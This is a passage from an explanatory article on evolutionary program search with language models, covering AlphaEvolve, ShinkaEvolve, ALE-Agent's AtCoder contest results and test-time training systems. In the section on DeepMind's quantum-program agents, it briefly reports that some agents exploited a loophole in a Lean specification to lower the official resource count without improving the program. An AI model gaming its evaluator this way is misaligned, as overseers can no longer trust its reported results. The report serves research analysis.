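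For many of the mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve evolved programs that searched for solutions. Each program received the best solution so far and had a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve it. The final solution often came from a series of programs, with early ones making large gains and later ones fine-tuning. Across more than 50 problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. As with an AHC entry, these results were partly due to the computing time that the programs used.

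### ShinkaEvolve: fewer wasted candidates

Sakana AI designed its open-source system ShinkaEvolve to need fewer candidate programs. *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) gives the rules for choosing parent programs, filtering out near-duplicates and deciding which model to call.

Like the other two systems, it uses islands. To choose a parent on an island, it gives each program a weight

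w = σ(λ(F − median)) × 1/(1 + children),

where F is the program's score, the median is taken over the island, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) rises from 0 to 1. A program's probability is its share of the total weight. A high score therefore raises the chance of selection, and each child lowers it.

Suppose an island contains only best fit and its one child, the exact-fit rule, with scores of −2 and −2.5. If λ is 10, the first factor is 0.92 for best fit and 0.08 for the exact-fit rule. Best fit already has a child, which halves its weight to 0.46. The loop would pick best fit as the parent 86% of the time and the exact-fit rule 14% of the time, compared with 0.7% for the exact-fit rule in the FunSearch example. These figures depend on λ, but the penalty for having children does not. After nine children, a program has a tenth of its original weight, so the loop turns to other programs unless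 that program is far ahead.

The model then edits the parent, rewrites it completely or combines it with another program from the archive. Every few generations, another model call summarizes which ideas have worked and adds recommendations to later prompts.

Before running a new program, ShinkaEvolve checks whether it is nearly a copy of an existing one. It converts the code into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts, and compares it with those of the other programs on the island. If the similarity exceeds 0.95, where 1 means identical, a language model judges whether the difference is meaningful. This second check helps because small edits can matter. For example, changing the 3 in the final bin-packing rule to a 4 would make it need an extra bin on input B. FunSearch groups programs by their scores, which reliably shows whether they behave alike on the inputs,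 but it has to run them first. ShinkaEvolve's filter avoids running near-copies, which saves more time when evaluations are slow.

ShinkaEvolve also learns which language model to use, with a method based on UCB1, a standard algorithm for choosing among options whose rewards are unknown. UCB1 favours options that have produced high rewards so far, but adds a bonus for those it has tried less often. A model receives a reward when its program beats both the parent and the initial program. If it beats the better of the two by g, the reward before rescaling is exp(g) − 1. An improvement of 2 therefore gets 6.4, more than the 5.2 that three improvements of 1 get in total. Lange and colleagues chose this formula to favour occasional large advances over safe, small ones.

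In ShinkaEvolve's main demonstration, the program had to place 26 circles in a square without overlaps and make the sum of their radii as large as possible. ShinkaEvolve beat AlphaEvolve's solution after trying fewer than 150 programs, while AlphaEvolve typically uses thousands. The two systems also called different models, so the search rules may not explain the whole difference.

### From fifth place to second on ahc039

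Lange and colleagues also tried ShinkaEvolve on the ten problems of the lite version of *ALE-Bench*. For each problem, they started from the best program that ALE-Agent had found. They ran ShinkaEvolve for 50 generations, scoring programs with the public evaluation, and then submitted the best one to the private evaluation. Scores rose by about 2.3% on average.

The most striking gain came on ahc039. Given a map of mackerel and sardine positions, the program must draw a polygon with horizontal and vertical sides that encloses as many mackerel and as few sardines as possible. ALE-Agent's program used simulated annealing and would have come fifth in the original contest, with a performance of 2,880. ShinkaEvolve's version would have come second, with 3,140.

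Two changes to the annealing explain much of the improvement. To judge a move, the program has to count the fish that the move adds to the polygon or removes from it. ALE-Agent's program already stored the fish in a kd-tree, which divides the map into smaller and smaller rectangles. ShinkaEvolve's version also stored the number of fish in each rectangle. When a rectangle lies entirely inside the area a move affects, the program can use the stored count instead of checking each fish, so it can try more moves before time runs out. The other change was a new kind of move that picks a fish on the wrong side of the boundary, such as a mackerel outside the polygon, and shifts the nearest edge to correct it. Each of these moves fixes at least one fish, whereas random moves often achieve nothing.

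A modest improvement was enough to move the entry from fifth place to second because it only had to overtake three entrants. Performance depends only on rank, so the size of the margin didn't matter. Each place near the top also adds many points, and these three added 260.

ahc039 was the best case out of ten, and ALE-Agent had done most of the work before ShinkaEvolve began. Lange and colleagues report that the new programs often stayed close to ALE-Agent's and that there was still much room for improvement compared with the top human solutions. They suspect that the search was too attached to its starting point. Islands can't do much about this when they all start from the same strong program, because a completely different method would probably score worse at first and rarely become a parent. There was at least one exception. On ahc025, which involves sorting items into groups of equal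 weight using only a balance scale, ShinkaEvolve eventually replaced annealing with simpler, more targeted moves.

### Which decisions the model makes

In all three systems, the model decides how to change a program, but it has little influence over which program to change.

| Decision | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as a good program | people | people, sometimes with a model grading | people |
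| Which code may change | people (one function) | people (marked blocks) | people (marked blocks) |
| Which program to build on | formula using score and length | undisclosed rule | formula using score and number of children |
| What to change | model | model | model |
| Which model to call | people | people, who set the mix | formula using past improvements |
| Whether a program is too similar to test | no such check | undisclosed | formula, then a model |
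| What advice to put in the prompt | people, optionally | people, sometimes a model | people and a model |

Romera-Paredes and colleagues believe their model makes little use of information about the problem, and they describe it as a source of varied, working code with occasional interesting ideas. The formula then uses scores to sort the good ideas from the bad. This can work well with a million attempts, but it requires little ability from the model to recognize a promising direction before the evaluator has scored it. AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve give the model more information and need far fewer programs. Ablations of all three systems test how much the individual parts contribute.

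People also intervene between runs. In the cap set work, FunSearch's first run raised the best known lower bound on how fast the largest cap set grows with n from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The researchers then read the winning program and noticed that it treated certain groups of positions in the same way. To make the pattern easier to see, they ran FunSearch again with a score that rewarded programs whose priorities matched the final set more closely. After confirming the symmetry, they rewrote the skeleton to search only for symmetric solutions. This much smaller search raised the bound to 2.2202. About four-fifths of the total gain therefore came after people had narrowed the problem, though FunSearch still had to find the better solutions, and the researchers might not have noticed the symmetry without its first program.

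The result was the largest improvement to that bound in 20 years, although the best known upper bound, 2.756, is still much higher. *Using a large language model to generate program mutations*, by the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2024), argues that the excitement about FunSearch was unwarranted because its contribution to mathematics was unexceptional and the technique was not especially promising compared with other uses of AI in mathematics. The numbers partly support his view of the contribution's size. His doubts about the technique are less convincing given what AlphaEvolve has since done with a similar method and better models.

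AlphaEvolve still needs a lot of preparation. The mathematicians Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao suggested most of the open problems on which it made discoveries and advised on how to set them up. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions. They often noticed what they had left out only after seeing the results. A report of a successful run may therefore omit earlier runs from which people learned how to write the evaluator.

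### Agent teams without a fixed loop

In November 2026, Google DeepMind's *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues, 2026) described how researchers used teams of Gemini 4 agents to find programs that need fewer resources to run on quantum computers. Each researcher chose their own setup, from a single agent to a hierarchy of agents working on different parts of a program. The agents decide what to try, which tools to use and when to give up on an idea, without a formula for choosing parents.

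A shared wiki serves as the archive. It contains the best verified program for each problem, reusable pieces of proof, and notes on promising ideas and dead ends. Agents can consult it as they work, whereas in AlphaEvolve the software selects the examples for each prompt. The teams also hold scheduled conferences to criticize proposals and discuss unproved ideas. One note in the wiki contained a proof that a certain shortcut could not work, which kept two other teams from pursuing it. A conventional archive of programs and scores has no obvious place for that kind of information.

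The evaluator also differs, because quantum computers large enough to run these programs don't exist yet and ordinary computers can't simulate them. Instead, people write a specification in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs. The specification states what the program must do and how to count the resources it uses, and the agents write the program and the proofs. A separate verifier checks the proofs and confirms that the agents haven't changed the specification. Because a proof covers every case in the specification, the scores contain no sampling noise, and picking the best program causes no selection bias. Specifications can still have loopholes, and one had to be revised after some agents exploited the way it counted one type of operation to lower the official resource count without improving the program.

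The teams measured the resources each simulation needed by multiplying the number of qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer) by the number of times it used a particularly resource-intensive operation. Compared with the best earlier methods, they cut this product by a factor of 11.8 for a simulation used in fusion research, 8.2 for a simulation of a light-driven chemical reaction and 2.5 for a simulation of an enzyme that breaks down medicines.

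Shirobokov and colleagues traced each improvement to the source of its main idea. On average across the three simulations, 61% of the reduction came from ideas within a team, 15% from other teams' entries in the wiki and 24% from conferences. The share from outside the team ranged from 13% for the fusion problem to 63% for the enzyme. In the light-driven reaction, the biggest single reduction, 34%, began as one team's conference proposal, which another team refined and proved. The researchers warn that credit is often hard to divide because one proof may combine ideas from several places. The percentages also don't measure how well a team would have done alone, since it might have found the same ideas later.

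People still choose the problems, write the specifications and interpret the results, and a specification limits what the agents can find. For the light-driven reaction, the researchers required programs to be correct even for physically impossible starting states, so that the comparison with the earlier method would be fair. This ruled out optimizations that work only for physically possible starting states.

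## ALE-Agent: tree search, expert hints and notes from earlier attempts

Sakana AI designed ALE-Agent for AHC problems. Imajuku and colleagues built the first version in the first half of 2025. It keeps its programs in a tree, picks the most promising one it hasn't yet developed and requests 30 new versions of it at once from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It has no islands and never picks a parent at random. A later version also summarizes lessons from its attempts and includes them in its next requests. In December 2025, that version won a contest against 804 people.

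### Thirty children per program

The model writes a first batch of programs from the problem statement alone, and the agent tests each on the same 50 inputs. The agent then repeatedly takes the best program that has not yet been a parent, asks the model for 30 children, tests them and adds them to the tree. This is best-first search, and the large batch of children is an idea from beam search.

ALE-Agent ranks programs by combining their score with the share of the 50 inputs on which they run correctly. Correct runs matter because one failed input can lose the program its whole score, as in ahc006, but testing on 50 inputs can miss a failure. In the plain loop, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes wrote programs that took 1.98 of the 2 seconds allowed. Small variations in timing during the private evaluation pushed a few runs over the limit, which reduced the total score to zero. A program that runs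 out of time on one input in 100 has a 61% chance of passing 50 inputs, but a 5% chance of passing 300.

Each program can be a parent only once. An invented run on ahc006 shows the effect, with three children per parent instead of 30. Scores are in thousands of points.

| Round | Parent | Children |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | A 1,420; B 1,510; C 1,300 |
| 2 | B | D 1,560; E 1,490; F 1,530 |
| 3 | D | G 1,550; H 1,540; I 1,500 |
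| 4 | G | J 1,480; K 1,510; L 1,525 |

In round 3, none of the children beats D. A loop that always built on its best program would keep returning to D, perhaps for the rest of the contest. ALE-Agent moves on to G, then to H, and if H's children are also poor, it goes back to F, which doesn't contain the changes that produced D. If it finds nothing better, it still submits D.

To create a child, the agent sends the model the parent's code with its score on each input, the best program so far with its scores, and a hint. The model replies with a plan in words, then writes code over three turns. The agent keeps whichever of the three versions scores best as the child.

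A model of this kind can take several minutes to respond, while testing a program takes about 10 seconds, so an agent that made one request at a time would leave its processors idle. Sending 30 requests at once keeps them busy. Imajuku and colleagues report a total of about 1,000 programs per problem. Testing these one after another takes about 2.8 of the four hours, so a much wider tree would have needed more processors as well as more model calls. With three programs per child, 1,000 programs make about 330 children, or 11 rounds of 30. The search is therefore broad and shallow, and even its final program is at most about 11 generations from the start.

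### The four hints

The researchers wrote four hints, and the agent chooses among them at random. In one, they ask the model which algorithms and data structures slow the program down and how to speed it up. Two are about simulated annealing, specifically how the program represents a solution and which changes it tries. In the fourth, they suggest adding or improving a beam search. All four include an instruction to think broadly and explain ideas before writing any code.

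The hints contain nothing about the specific problem, but they steer the model towards particular methods. For annealing, they cover the choice of moves and the speed of the code, but not how the temperature falls. The hint on moves is to balance small and large ones, make sure that they can reach every valid solution, and keep solutions valid along the way.

### Three versions on ten problems

Imajuku and colleagues tested how much the agent's parts contribute by running three versions of it on the ten problems of the lite benchmark, for up to four hours each. All three versions used Gemini 2.5 Pro.

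| | Base agent | With hints | Full agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children per parent | 1 | 1 | 30 |
| Hints and three coding turns | no | yes | yes |
| Summary of earlier attempts | yes | yes | no |
| Average performance | 1,167 | 1,264 | 1,879 |
| Short contests | 1,121 | 1,448 | 2,285 |
| Long contests | 1,213 | 1,079 | 1,474 |
| Cost per problem | $7.64 | $11.12 | $100.33 |

Each step changed more than one thing. The version with hints also has the three coding turns, whereas the base agent accepts a new program as soon as it passes all the tests, so some of the 97-point gain could come from the extra turns.

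It is also unclear whether performance improved. Each version was run only once per problem. The changes ranged from a gain of 608 points to a loss of 449, and the average change has a standard error of about 107 points. Performance rose by an average of 327 points on the five short contests and fell by an average of 134 on the five long ones. Hints about annealing may have helped where annealing suits the problem and distracted the model elsewhere, but differences of this size could also be chance.

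The gain from the last step is much less likely to be due to chance. The full agent did better than the version with hints on all ten problems, by 616 points on average, but it also spent nine times as much. At about 11 cents per response, $100 pays for nearly 900 responses, while the version with hints received about 80.

The narrower versions could not have spent more in the same time, because they wait for each response before making the next request. At roughly three minutes per response, they get only about 80 responses in four hours. Being able to spend more money on more attempts before time runs out is a real advantage in a timed contest, but there are simpler ways to do that than a tree search. One could run nine copies of the version with hints in parallel and submit the best program that any of them found. If that also reached a performance of around 1,900, the method of choosing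 parents would account for little of the improvement. The ablation does not include this comparison or a version with the wide search and no hints.

A live contest fills the second gap for one problem. With AtCoder's permission, a development version of the agent entered AHC046 using only the wide search. It grew two trees with 50 children per parent, checked its best program every five minutes and submitted it whenever it had improved. It finished 154th, with a performance of 1,915. In the ablation, performance on the same problem was 725 for the base agent, 737 with hints and 2,153 for the full agent. Hints alone therefore made almost no difference on this problem, and the wide search without hints achieved most of the full agent's gain. The live agent's trees were wider than the one used in the ablation, which may have helped it.

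### Why long contests were harder

The base agent did slightly better on long contests than on short ones. The full agent, with the parts Imajuku and colleagues added, did better on short contests, because the additions raised performance by 1,164 points there and by only 261 on long ones.

Time is one likely reason. Entrants in the five long contests had between 199 and 343 hours, 50 to 86 times as long as the agent's four, so its performance of 1,474 against them may be better than it looks. On the short problems, the agent and the people both had four hours.

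The kind of problem probably matters too. Sakana AI reports that the agent struggled with problems that call for something other than annealing, and with designing an algorithm by running a program, watching how it behaves and working out what to change. It sometimes failed to fix bugs. It repeatedly exceeded the time limit because it misjudged how long its code would take, and it kept improving parts of a program that hardly affected the score.

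That last habit suggests weak judgment, the ability to choose a promising direction before the evaluator has scored it. With 30 children per parent, the agent can make many poor choices in a short contest and still progress, because it needs only one good child to continue from. In two weeks, people can also recover from many poor choices, and they can run the experiments that the agent handled badly. The benchmark doesn't show whether the hours or the type of problem matters more, because nobody let the agent run for two weeks.

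### Twenty-first place in AHC047

On 18 May 2025, ALE-Agent entered AHC047, a four-hour contest, and came 21st among more than 1,000 participants. Sakana AI highlights two improvements the agent made during the contest.

The first was a faster way to calculate the score inside the annealing loop. The program used an approximation based on the Poisson distribution, which describes how often a rare event happens over many chances. If the event happens λ times on average, the probability that it happens at least once is 1 − exp(−λ). This short formula can replace a long calculation, so annealing can try more changes in the same time. Sakana AI calls this speed-up essential for a high score in that contest.

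The second improvement was a better set of annealing moves. The agent's initial solution had about 40 lines of code for them and its final one had 280, with more varied and efficient moves. This took the entry from 82nd place to 21st. Both improvements are of the kind suggested in the hints, and neither required a new overall method. That fits the view of Yoichi Iwata, who oversees AHC at AtCoder and co-authored *ALE-Bench*. He commented that ALE-Agent tended to choose methods the problem's author had expected, and reached the top ranks by implementing and tuning them better than the many people who chose the same ones.

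### Notes shared between attempts

The base agent included a summary of recent attempts in each request to the model. Imajuku and colleagues removed the summary from the full version because they thought 30 requests containing the same history might produce similar programs.

By December 2025, Sakana AI had reintroduced shared history in a different form. The company says its newer agent generates many programs at once, summarizes the results as insights and uses these to write the next programs. It also calls two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, instead of one.

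Suppose 10 of 30 programs change how a plan begins and score far higher than the other 20, which adjust later details. The 2025 tree search would pass on the best program's code, and the model would have to guess which features made it good. A summary of all 30 can also show that the beginning matters more than the later details, so the next round can concentrate on the beginning. If the summary is wrong, however, it can misdirect the whole next round. ShinkaEvolve's periodic recommendations work similarly and carry the same risk.

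### The production-planning problem in AHC058

AHC058 took place on 14 December 2025 and lasted four hours. The aim was to have as many apples as possible after 500 turns. There are ten types of machine, each with four levels. Machines at level 0 produce apples, machines at level 1 produce level-0 machines, and so on. The program can upgrade one machine per turn, and the costs vary widely.

Investment at the higher levels compounds. In a simplified version where every machine makes one thing per turn, a level-0 machine produces 500 apples in 500 turns. A level-1 machine leads to about 125,000, because each machine it makes goes on producing, and a level-2 machine leads to about 21 million. Early money should therefore go into the upper levels. But an upper-level machine is worth nothing unless the machines below it also work, so a program has to concentrate on a few types and develop them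 together.

itigo's *AHC 058 解説* (2025), the official guide to the solutions, compares several methods by the place each would have taken. A simple greedy program would have come 680th. An annealing program that starts with a basic plan and changes, deletes, adds or swaps single upgrades would have come 46th. The best of the listed methods would have come fifth. itigo is the contest name of Hiroomi Nochide, who wrote the problem and works for the contest's host, the optimization company ALGO ARTIS.

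According to the guide, annealing works well for choosing when to upgrade but poorly for choosing which type of machine to invest in. Suppose a plan puts everything into type A, and type B would be better. Moving one upgrade from A to B lowers the score, because it weakens A's chain of machines while B's chain is still too incomplete to produce anything. Annealing would have to accept a long series of such losses before the switch raised the score above its starting point.

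### How ALE-Agent won

ALE-Agent made its first submission two hours into the contest and immediately took first place in the provisional standings. It then competed closely with a human entrant, yosupo, regained the lead after about two and a half hours and kept it until the end. This was its first win, and Sakana AI believes it was also the first by any AI agent in a major real-time optimization contest. An OpenAI agent had come second in the 2025 world finals.

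The winning program builds a plan with a greedy method and then improves it by annealing. Many people took the same approach, but Sakana AI identifies several features in its analysis that set the program apart.

The greedy part has adjustable parameters and some randomness, so it can produce a range of plans. It also uses a rule that the agent called "virtual power", which treats machines that aren't yet operating as if they already had some value. An ordinary greedy rule might give no value to a machine that builds idle machines, and so never start a new chain. Virtual power lets the program make the first investment in a chain and then go on to complete the rest.

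The annealing part makes small moves, such as changing one of the 500 steps or swapping two of them, and three kinds of large move, which use the greedy method to rebuild much of the plan at once. One large move can abandon type A and develop type B without passing through the bad plans in between. Sakana AI found that these large moves contributed significantly to the score. The program also uses precomputed tables to simulate plans very fast, so it can try more of them before time runs out.

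One of the 2025 hints asked the model to balance small and large moves. Sakana AI says the newer agent also received domain knowledge, but doesn't give the prompts. If the prompts still included that hint, people had pointed the model towards the idea that won the contest. The model would still have had to work out which large moves suited this problem, since a general hint about balance doesn't specify the three kinds of greedy reconstruction it used.

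ALE-Agent won by 0.08%, with 848,373,282 points to the best human's 847,674,723, according to Wizwand's *Scheduling on AtCoder Heuristic Contest ahc058 (official leaderboard)*. The gap between the best two humans was 0.09%. Different test inputs might have changed the order. If we assume that the difference between the top two programs had a standard deviation of 1% across inputs, its standard error over 100 inputs would be 0.1%, which is more than the winning margin. The agent still clearly belonged among the leaders, since it scored 2.5% higher than the annealing program in 46th place.

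In four hours, the agent made 2,654 calls to GPT-5.2 and 2,119 to Gemini 3 Pro, a combined rate of about one every three seconds. The calls cost about $1,000, and servers and other infrastructure brought the total to about $1,300. The cost of the calls alone was ten times the full agent's cost per problem in the ablation.

### What the logs and the experts say about judgment

Sakana AI describes some of the insights in the agent's logs. In one, the agent connected the problem with investment and compound interest. Others were about the search itself, such as the observation that different initial strategies led to very different results. The agent also used mathematics to devise fast algorithms from early on.

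The point about initial strategies is close to Iwata's view. He considers the choice of which machine types to invest in to be the core of the problem, and explains that simple local changes can't easily reverse it later. So the agent did identify the central difficulty. But its insights summarize programs that the evaluator has already scored, which makes them evidence of learning from results. Needing few programs to find the right direction would be evidence of judgment, but Sakana AI doesn't report when in the run the agent found it.

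Before the contest, Nochide expected the problem to be hard for language models. He thought that a good greedy method would require insight from experiments, and that a high score would be impossible without it. After reading the logs, he reported that the agent had tried a vast number of patterns in promising directions and found a clever annealing method that nobody had anticipated when the problem was written. He did not find the experimental insight he had been looking for. He thought that people had still done the greedy part better and that human thinking remained more accurate. He attributed the agent's advantage to the large number of trials combined with the model's reasoning.

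Iwata, by contrast, thinks the agent gained its lead by rebuilding plans with a variety of greedy methods. He had expected entrants to compare many overall plans with a fast, rough solver and then refine the best ones, but ALE-Agent and yosupo both used large moves instead. The two comments are compatible. The quality of the greedy rule matters most when building one plan from scratch. Inside an annealing loop, several mediocre rules that suggest different plans can be more useful than one good rule that always suggests the same plan, because annealing can reject the bad suggestions.

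Both experts were impressed, and Iwata wrote that the agent had gone a step beyond the expected methods it usually uses. Sakana AI published their comments in its own announcement, so these are not independent reviews, though Nochide's carry more weight because they include criticisms. Sakana AI goes further and presents the result as proof that AI can make original scientific discoveries. The method was new to the problem's author, but it was within reach of a strong human contestant, since yosupo arrived at the same general approach in the same four hours.

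The comparison with yosupo also suggests that the agent depended heavily on the number of trials. It made 4,773 model calls to finish 0.08% ahead of yosupo, who revised the program no more than a dozen times, going by Sakana AI's estimate for human entrants. Not every call produced a new program, and people reject many ideas without writing them down, but the difference is so large that yosupo must have needed to test far fewer programs. Sakana AI seems to see this as a weakness too, and wants future versions to rely less on huge numbers of calls and to combine trial and error with more efficient, human-like thinking.

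It is unclear how much the insights helped. Sakana AI concluded that they played an important role, alongside the number of calls and the domain knowledge, but there is no ablation of the newer agent to support this. The models, the number of calls and the treatment of earlier attempts all changed between the benchmark runs and AHC058, and any of these could account for much of the improvement.

### The overall record

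Sakana AI calculates a virtual rating of 2,592 for ALE-Agent, which would put it 66th among AtCoder's active users, or in about the top 1%. This probably overstates its usual level, because AtCoder's formula gives more weight to the best results, such as the AHC058 win. The rating also combines results from different systems. The agent that came 154th in AHC046 had no hints and used Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the one that won AHC058 had notes from earlier attempts and used two newer models. Sakana AI acknowledges that AI does not always match the best human contestants, and one of its goals is more consistent results.

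There is little evidence of how the agent has done since then. It did not win AHC061 in 2026, where AtCoder lists an entrant called cuthbert in first place. In August 2026, AtCoder banned generative AI in short contests, although ALE-Agent had always taken part by special permission. AHC046, AHC047 and AHC058 each lasted four hours, so they did not test the agent over the days or weeks of a long contest.

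## Systems that retrain the model during the search

FunSearch, AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and ALE-Agent improve their prompts during a run but never change the models they call. Two newer systems, ThetaEvolve and TTT-Discover, also train the model on its own attempts during the search, which is called test-time training.

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Reinforcement learning adjusts the weights to make high-reward outputs more likely. Developers normally do this on many problems before releasing a model. In test-time training, the model trains only on the problem being solved, and the reward comes from the evaluator. A program's score therefore affects both what the loop builds on next and the weights of the model that writes the next programs.

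### One step of the loop

*ThetaEvolve* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) adds training to OpenEvolve, an open-source imitation of AlphaEvolve. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) describes TTT-Discover. Both systems write 512 programs per step, score them and update the model's weights before the next step.

| | ThetaEvolve | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|
| Programs per step | 16 from each of 32 parents | 64 from each of 8 parents |
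| Choice of parents | islands and MAP-Elites | formula using rewards and visits |
| Training favours | a high average reward | a high best reward |
| Steps per run | 65 to 200 | 50 |
| Main models | two open models with 1.5 and 8 billion weights | gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open model with about 120 billion |

On an AtCoder problem, TTT-Discover's reward is the program's score on locally generated inputs, or zero if the program fails or exceeds the limits. ThetaEvolve gives failures negative rewards, from −0.1 for an invalid solution to −0.4 for a reply with no edits. It also penalizes copies of any program in the archive, because training could otherwise teach the model to repeat its earlier successful programs.

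Some scores need rescaling before they are useful for training. On one problem, good programs score between 0.91 and 0.96, so the difference between 0.940 and 0.945 is tiny compared with the difference between a valid program and a failure. ThetaEvolve rescales that range to 0–3, so the two scores become rewards of 1.8 and 2.1. People choose the range for each problem.

TTT-Discover builds on the programs with the highest values of

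Q + c(R_max − R_min) × P × √(1 + T)/(1 + n).

Q is the highest reward among a program's children, or the program's own reward if it has no children yet. P is larger for programs that rank higher in the archive, and R_max − R_min is the range of rewards in the archive. T is the number of parents used so far, n is the number of times the search has built on this program or its descendants, and c is set to 1. A program can become a parent because one of its children earned a high reward or because the search has rarely built on it. Within a step, no parent is an ancestor or descendant of another, which keeps the eight groups varied.

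Training depends on this reuse of earlier programs. Suppose an excellent program is five improvements away, and the model has a 1 in 100 chance of finding each one. If it starts from scratch every time, it must make all five at once, with a probability of 1 in 10 billion, so it has almost no successes to learn from. With an archive, it can make them one at a time, and each takes about 100 attempts. In tests by Wang and colleagues, training that always restarted from the initial program did worse than their archive search without training.

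### Training for the average or for the best result

ThetaEvolve uses a standard method called GRPO, which compares each program's reward with the average of its group. This teaches the model to write better programs on average. Yuksekgonul and colleagues argue that a search needs only one excellent program, however bad the others are. Their objective is to maximize

J(θ) = E_s[ log E_a[ exp(β(s) R(s, a)) ] ],

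where θ stands for the weights, s for the parent, a for the model's response and R for its reward. E means an average, the outer one over parents and the inner one over responses. If β is close to zero, maximizing J is much like maximizing the average reward. As β grows, the highest rewards count for more and more.

Suppose one version of a model writes four programs that each earn a reward of 6, and another writes four with rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 10. The first has the higher average, 6 against 2.5. With β = 1, J is 6 for the first version and 8.6 for the second, so TTT-Discover would favor the second, even though three of its four programs earn 0.

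The two objectives can also train the model in opposite directions on the same results. In the next example, four programs come from one parent. A positive number means training makes similar programs more likely, and a negative number means it makes them less likely.

| Program | Reward | Average objective (GRPO) | Best-result objective, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −1.67 | −1.00 |
| B | 6 | +0.33 | −0.57 |
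| C | 6 | +0.33 | −0.57 |
| D | 8 | +1.00 | +2.15 |

The GRPO column is each program's reward minus the group average of 5, all divided by the standard deviation of 3. The last column is exp(βR) divided by its group average, minus 1. Programs B and C are better than average, so GRPO makes the model more likely to produce them, but the best-result objective makes it less likely to because D is better still. The actual TTT-Discover objective compares each program with the average of the others in its group, which favours D even more, and adds a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

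The system sets β separately for each group so that the weight is about as concentrated as if half the programs shared all of it equally. In the example, this gives β = 0.96. Late in a run, when improvements are tiny, β rises, so the best programs still stand out.

This objective probably makes evaluator noise more harmful, since a program that scores well by luck gets the same extra weight as one that is really better. *PACEvolve++* (2026) points out that slow evaluators make large groups impractical, and in a small group each program can be compared with only a few others.

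### What training added to the search

Yuksekgonul and colleagues compared TTT-Discover with 25,600 independent attempts by the same model, the number of programs in a full run. That comparison removes both training and the reuse of earlier programs. They also ran OpenEvolve, which reuses earlier programs but doesn't train the model, with the same model and number of attempts. It did worse than TTT-Discover on all four problems where they tried it, three in mathematics and one in biology, but its prompts grew so long that many of the model's responses were cut off. They tested TTT-Discover's own search, without training, on only one problem, speeding up TriMul, an operation in the protein-structure program AlphaFold, on a graphics processor. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?*, later ran that search,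 without training, on the three mathematical problems. All the results in this table are for gpt-oss-120b, except in the last column.

| Problem | Reuse and training | Reuse only | Neither | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum overlap (lower is better) | 0.380876 | 0.380945 | 0.380906 | 0.380924 |
| First autocorrelation (lower) | 1.50287 | 1.50597 | 1.51004 | 1.50313 |
| Second autocorrelation (higher) | 0.9591 | 0.9537 | 0.9344 | 0.9610 |
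| TriMul, microseconds (lower) | 1,203 | 2,061 | 5,352 | 1,371 |
| ahc039 (higher) | 567,062 | – | 554,171 | 566,997 |
| ahc058 (higher) | 848,414,228 | – | 772,429,752 | 848,373,282 |

The minimum overlap problem, which Paul Erdős posed in 1955, is to split the numbers from 1 to 2n into two equal-sized sets so that the most common difference between a number in the first set and one in the second occurs as few times as possible. With the numbers 1 to 4, the split {1, 2} and {3, 4} produces the difference −2 twice, while {1, 4} and {2, 3} produces every difference at most once. TTT-Discover lowered the best known upper bound on this minimum count, divided by n, for large n. Independent attempts also beat the previous record and account for more than a third of the total improvement. The autocorrelation problems involve finding functions that behave in a particular way when convolved with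 themselves, for example by having the lowest possible peak. TTT-Discover set a record on the first of these problems but fell short of the record on the second.

Training with reuse beat reuse alone in all four cases where the table has both results. On TriMul, reuse alone cut the time from 5,352 to 2,061 microseconds, and adding training cut it to 1,203. Training without reuse reached 5,274. The training objective also mattered. Training for the average reward, with reuse, gave 1,986, barely better than reuse alone. These are single runs, but the differences are large.

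The contest results are harder to interpret. The researchers ran the system after both contests had ended and submitted its best programs to AtCoder's official scoring. On ahc039, the fishing problem, they started from the same ALE-Agent program as ShinkaEvolve had, which was already good enough for fifth place. The final program would have won the contest by 65 points, or 0.01%. On ahc058, the production-planning problem, they started from scratch and beat ALE-Agent's winning score by 0.005%. Different test inputs could easily reverse margins this small. The only baseline with the same model was independent attempts, so these results also don't show whether the gain came from training or reuse.

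ThetaEvolve has no AtCoder results, but it offers a cleaner comparison of search with and without training. Wang and colleagues ran the same search both ways, three times each, on four mathematical problems. On all four, the 8-billion-weight model did better on average with training, and giving the untrained version 54% more programs did not eliminate the difference. On one problem, where lower is better, the averages were 1.521 with training, 1.550 without it, and 1.549 without it when given the extra programs. The smaller model gained more from training. When packing 26 circles into a square, it reached an average total radius of 2.35 with training and 2.10 without, even though the untrained version had three times as many programs.

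ThetaEvolve's two records are weaker evidence that training helps. Its record on the first autocorrelation problem came from runs that started from AlphaEvolve's best solution and used no training. In circle packing, the search beat AlphaEvolve both with and without training. The prompts also contained a lot of advice, including hints that GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 wrote for three of the problems.

### Cost and equal budgets

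Yuksekgonul and colleagues estimate that a TTT-Discover run costs about $500, or two cents per program. ALE-Agent's run on ahc058 cost more, at $1,300, but it had to finish in four hours. Liu and colleagues found that a 50-step TTT-Discover run with a much smaller model took about 12 hours, not counting the time to evaluate programs.

In these comparisons, the untrained searches produced at least as many programs as the trained ones, but the computing budgets were not equal because training needs extra computation. Liu and colleagues kept the model's weights fixed and instead gave it a written memory of lessons and strategies from earlier attempts. This took about a sixth of the computation of training, including the calls needed to maintain the memory. It beat the published results from training in all nine comparisons, which covered five problems and three models. Adding training to the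 memory made the results worse on both problems where they tried it.

They took the results with training from the original papers instead of rerunning those systems, so luck may explain some of the smaller differences. Their own run of ThetaEvolve without training reached 0.9474 on the second autocorrelation problem. Wang and colleagues' best results were 0.9433 without training and 0.9469 with it. The two results without training differ by 0.0041, which is more than the 0.0036 that training appeared to add.

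### Training only an adviser

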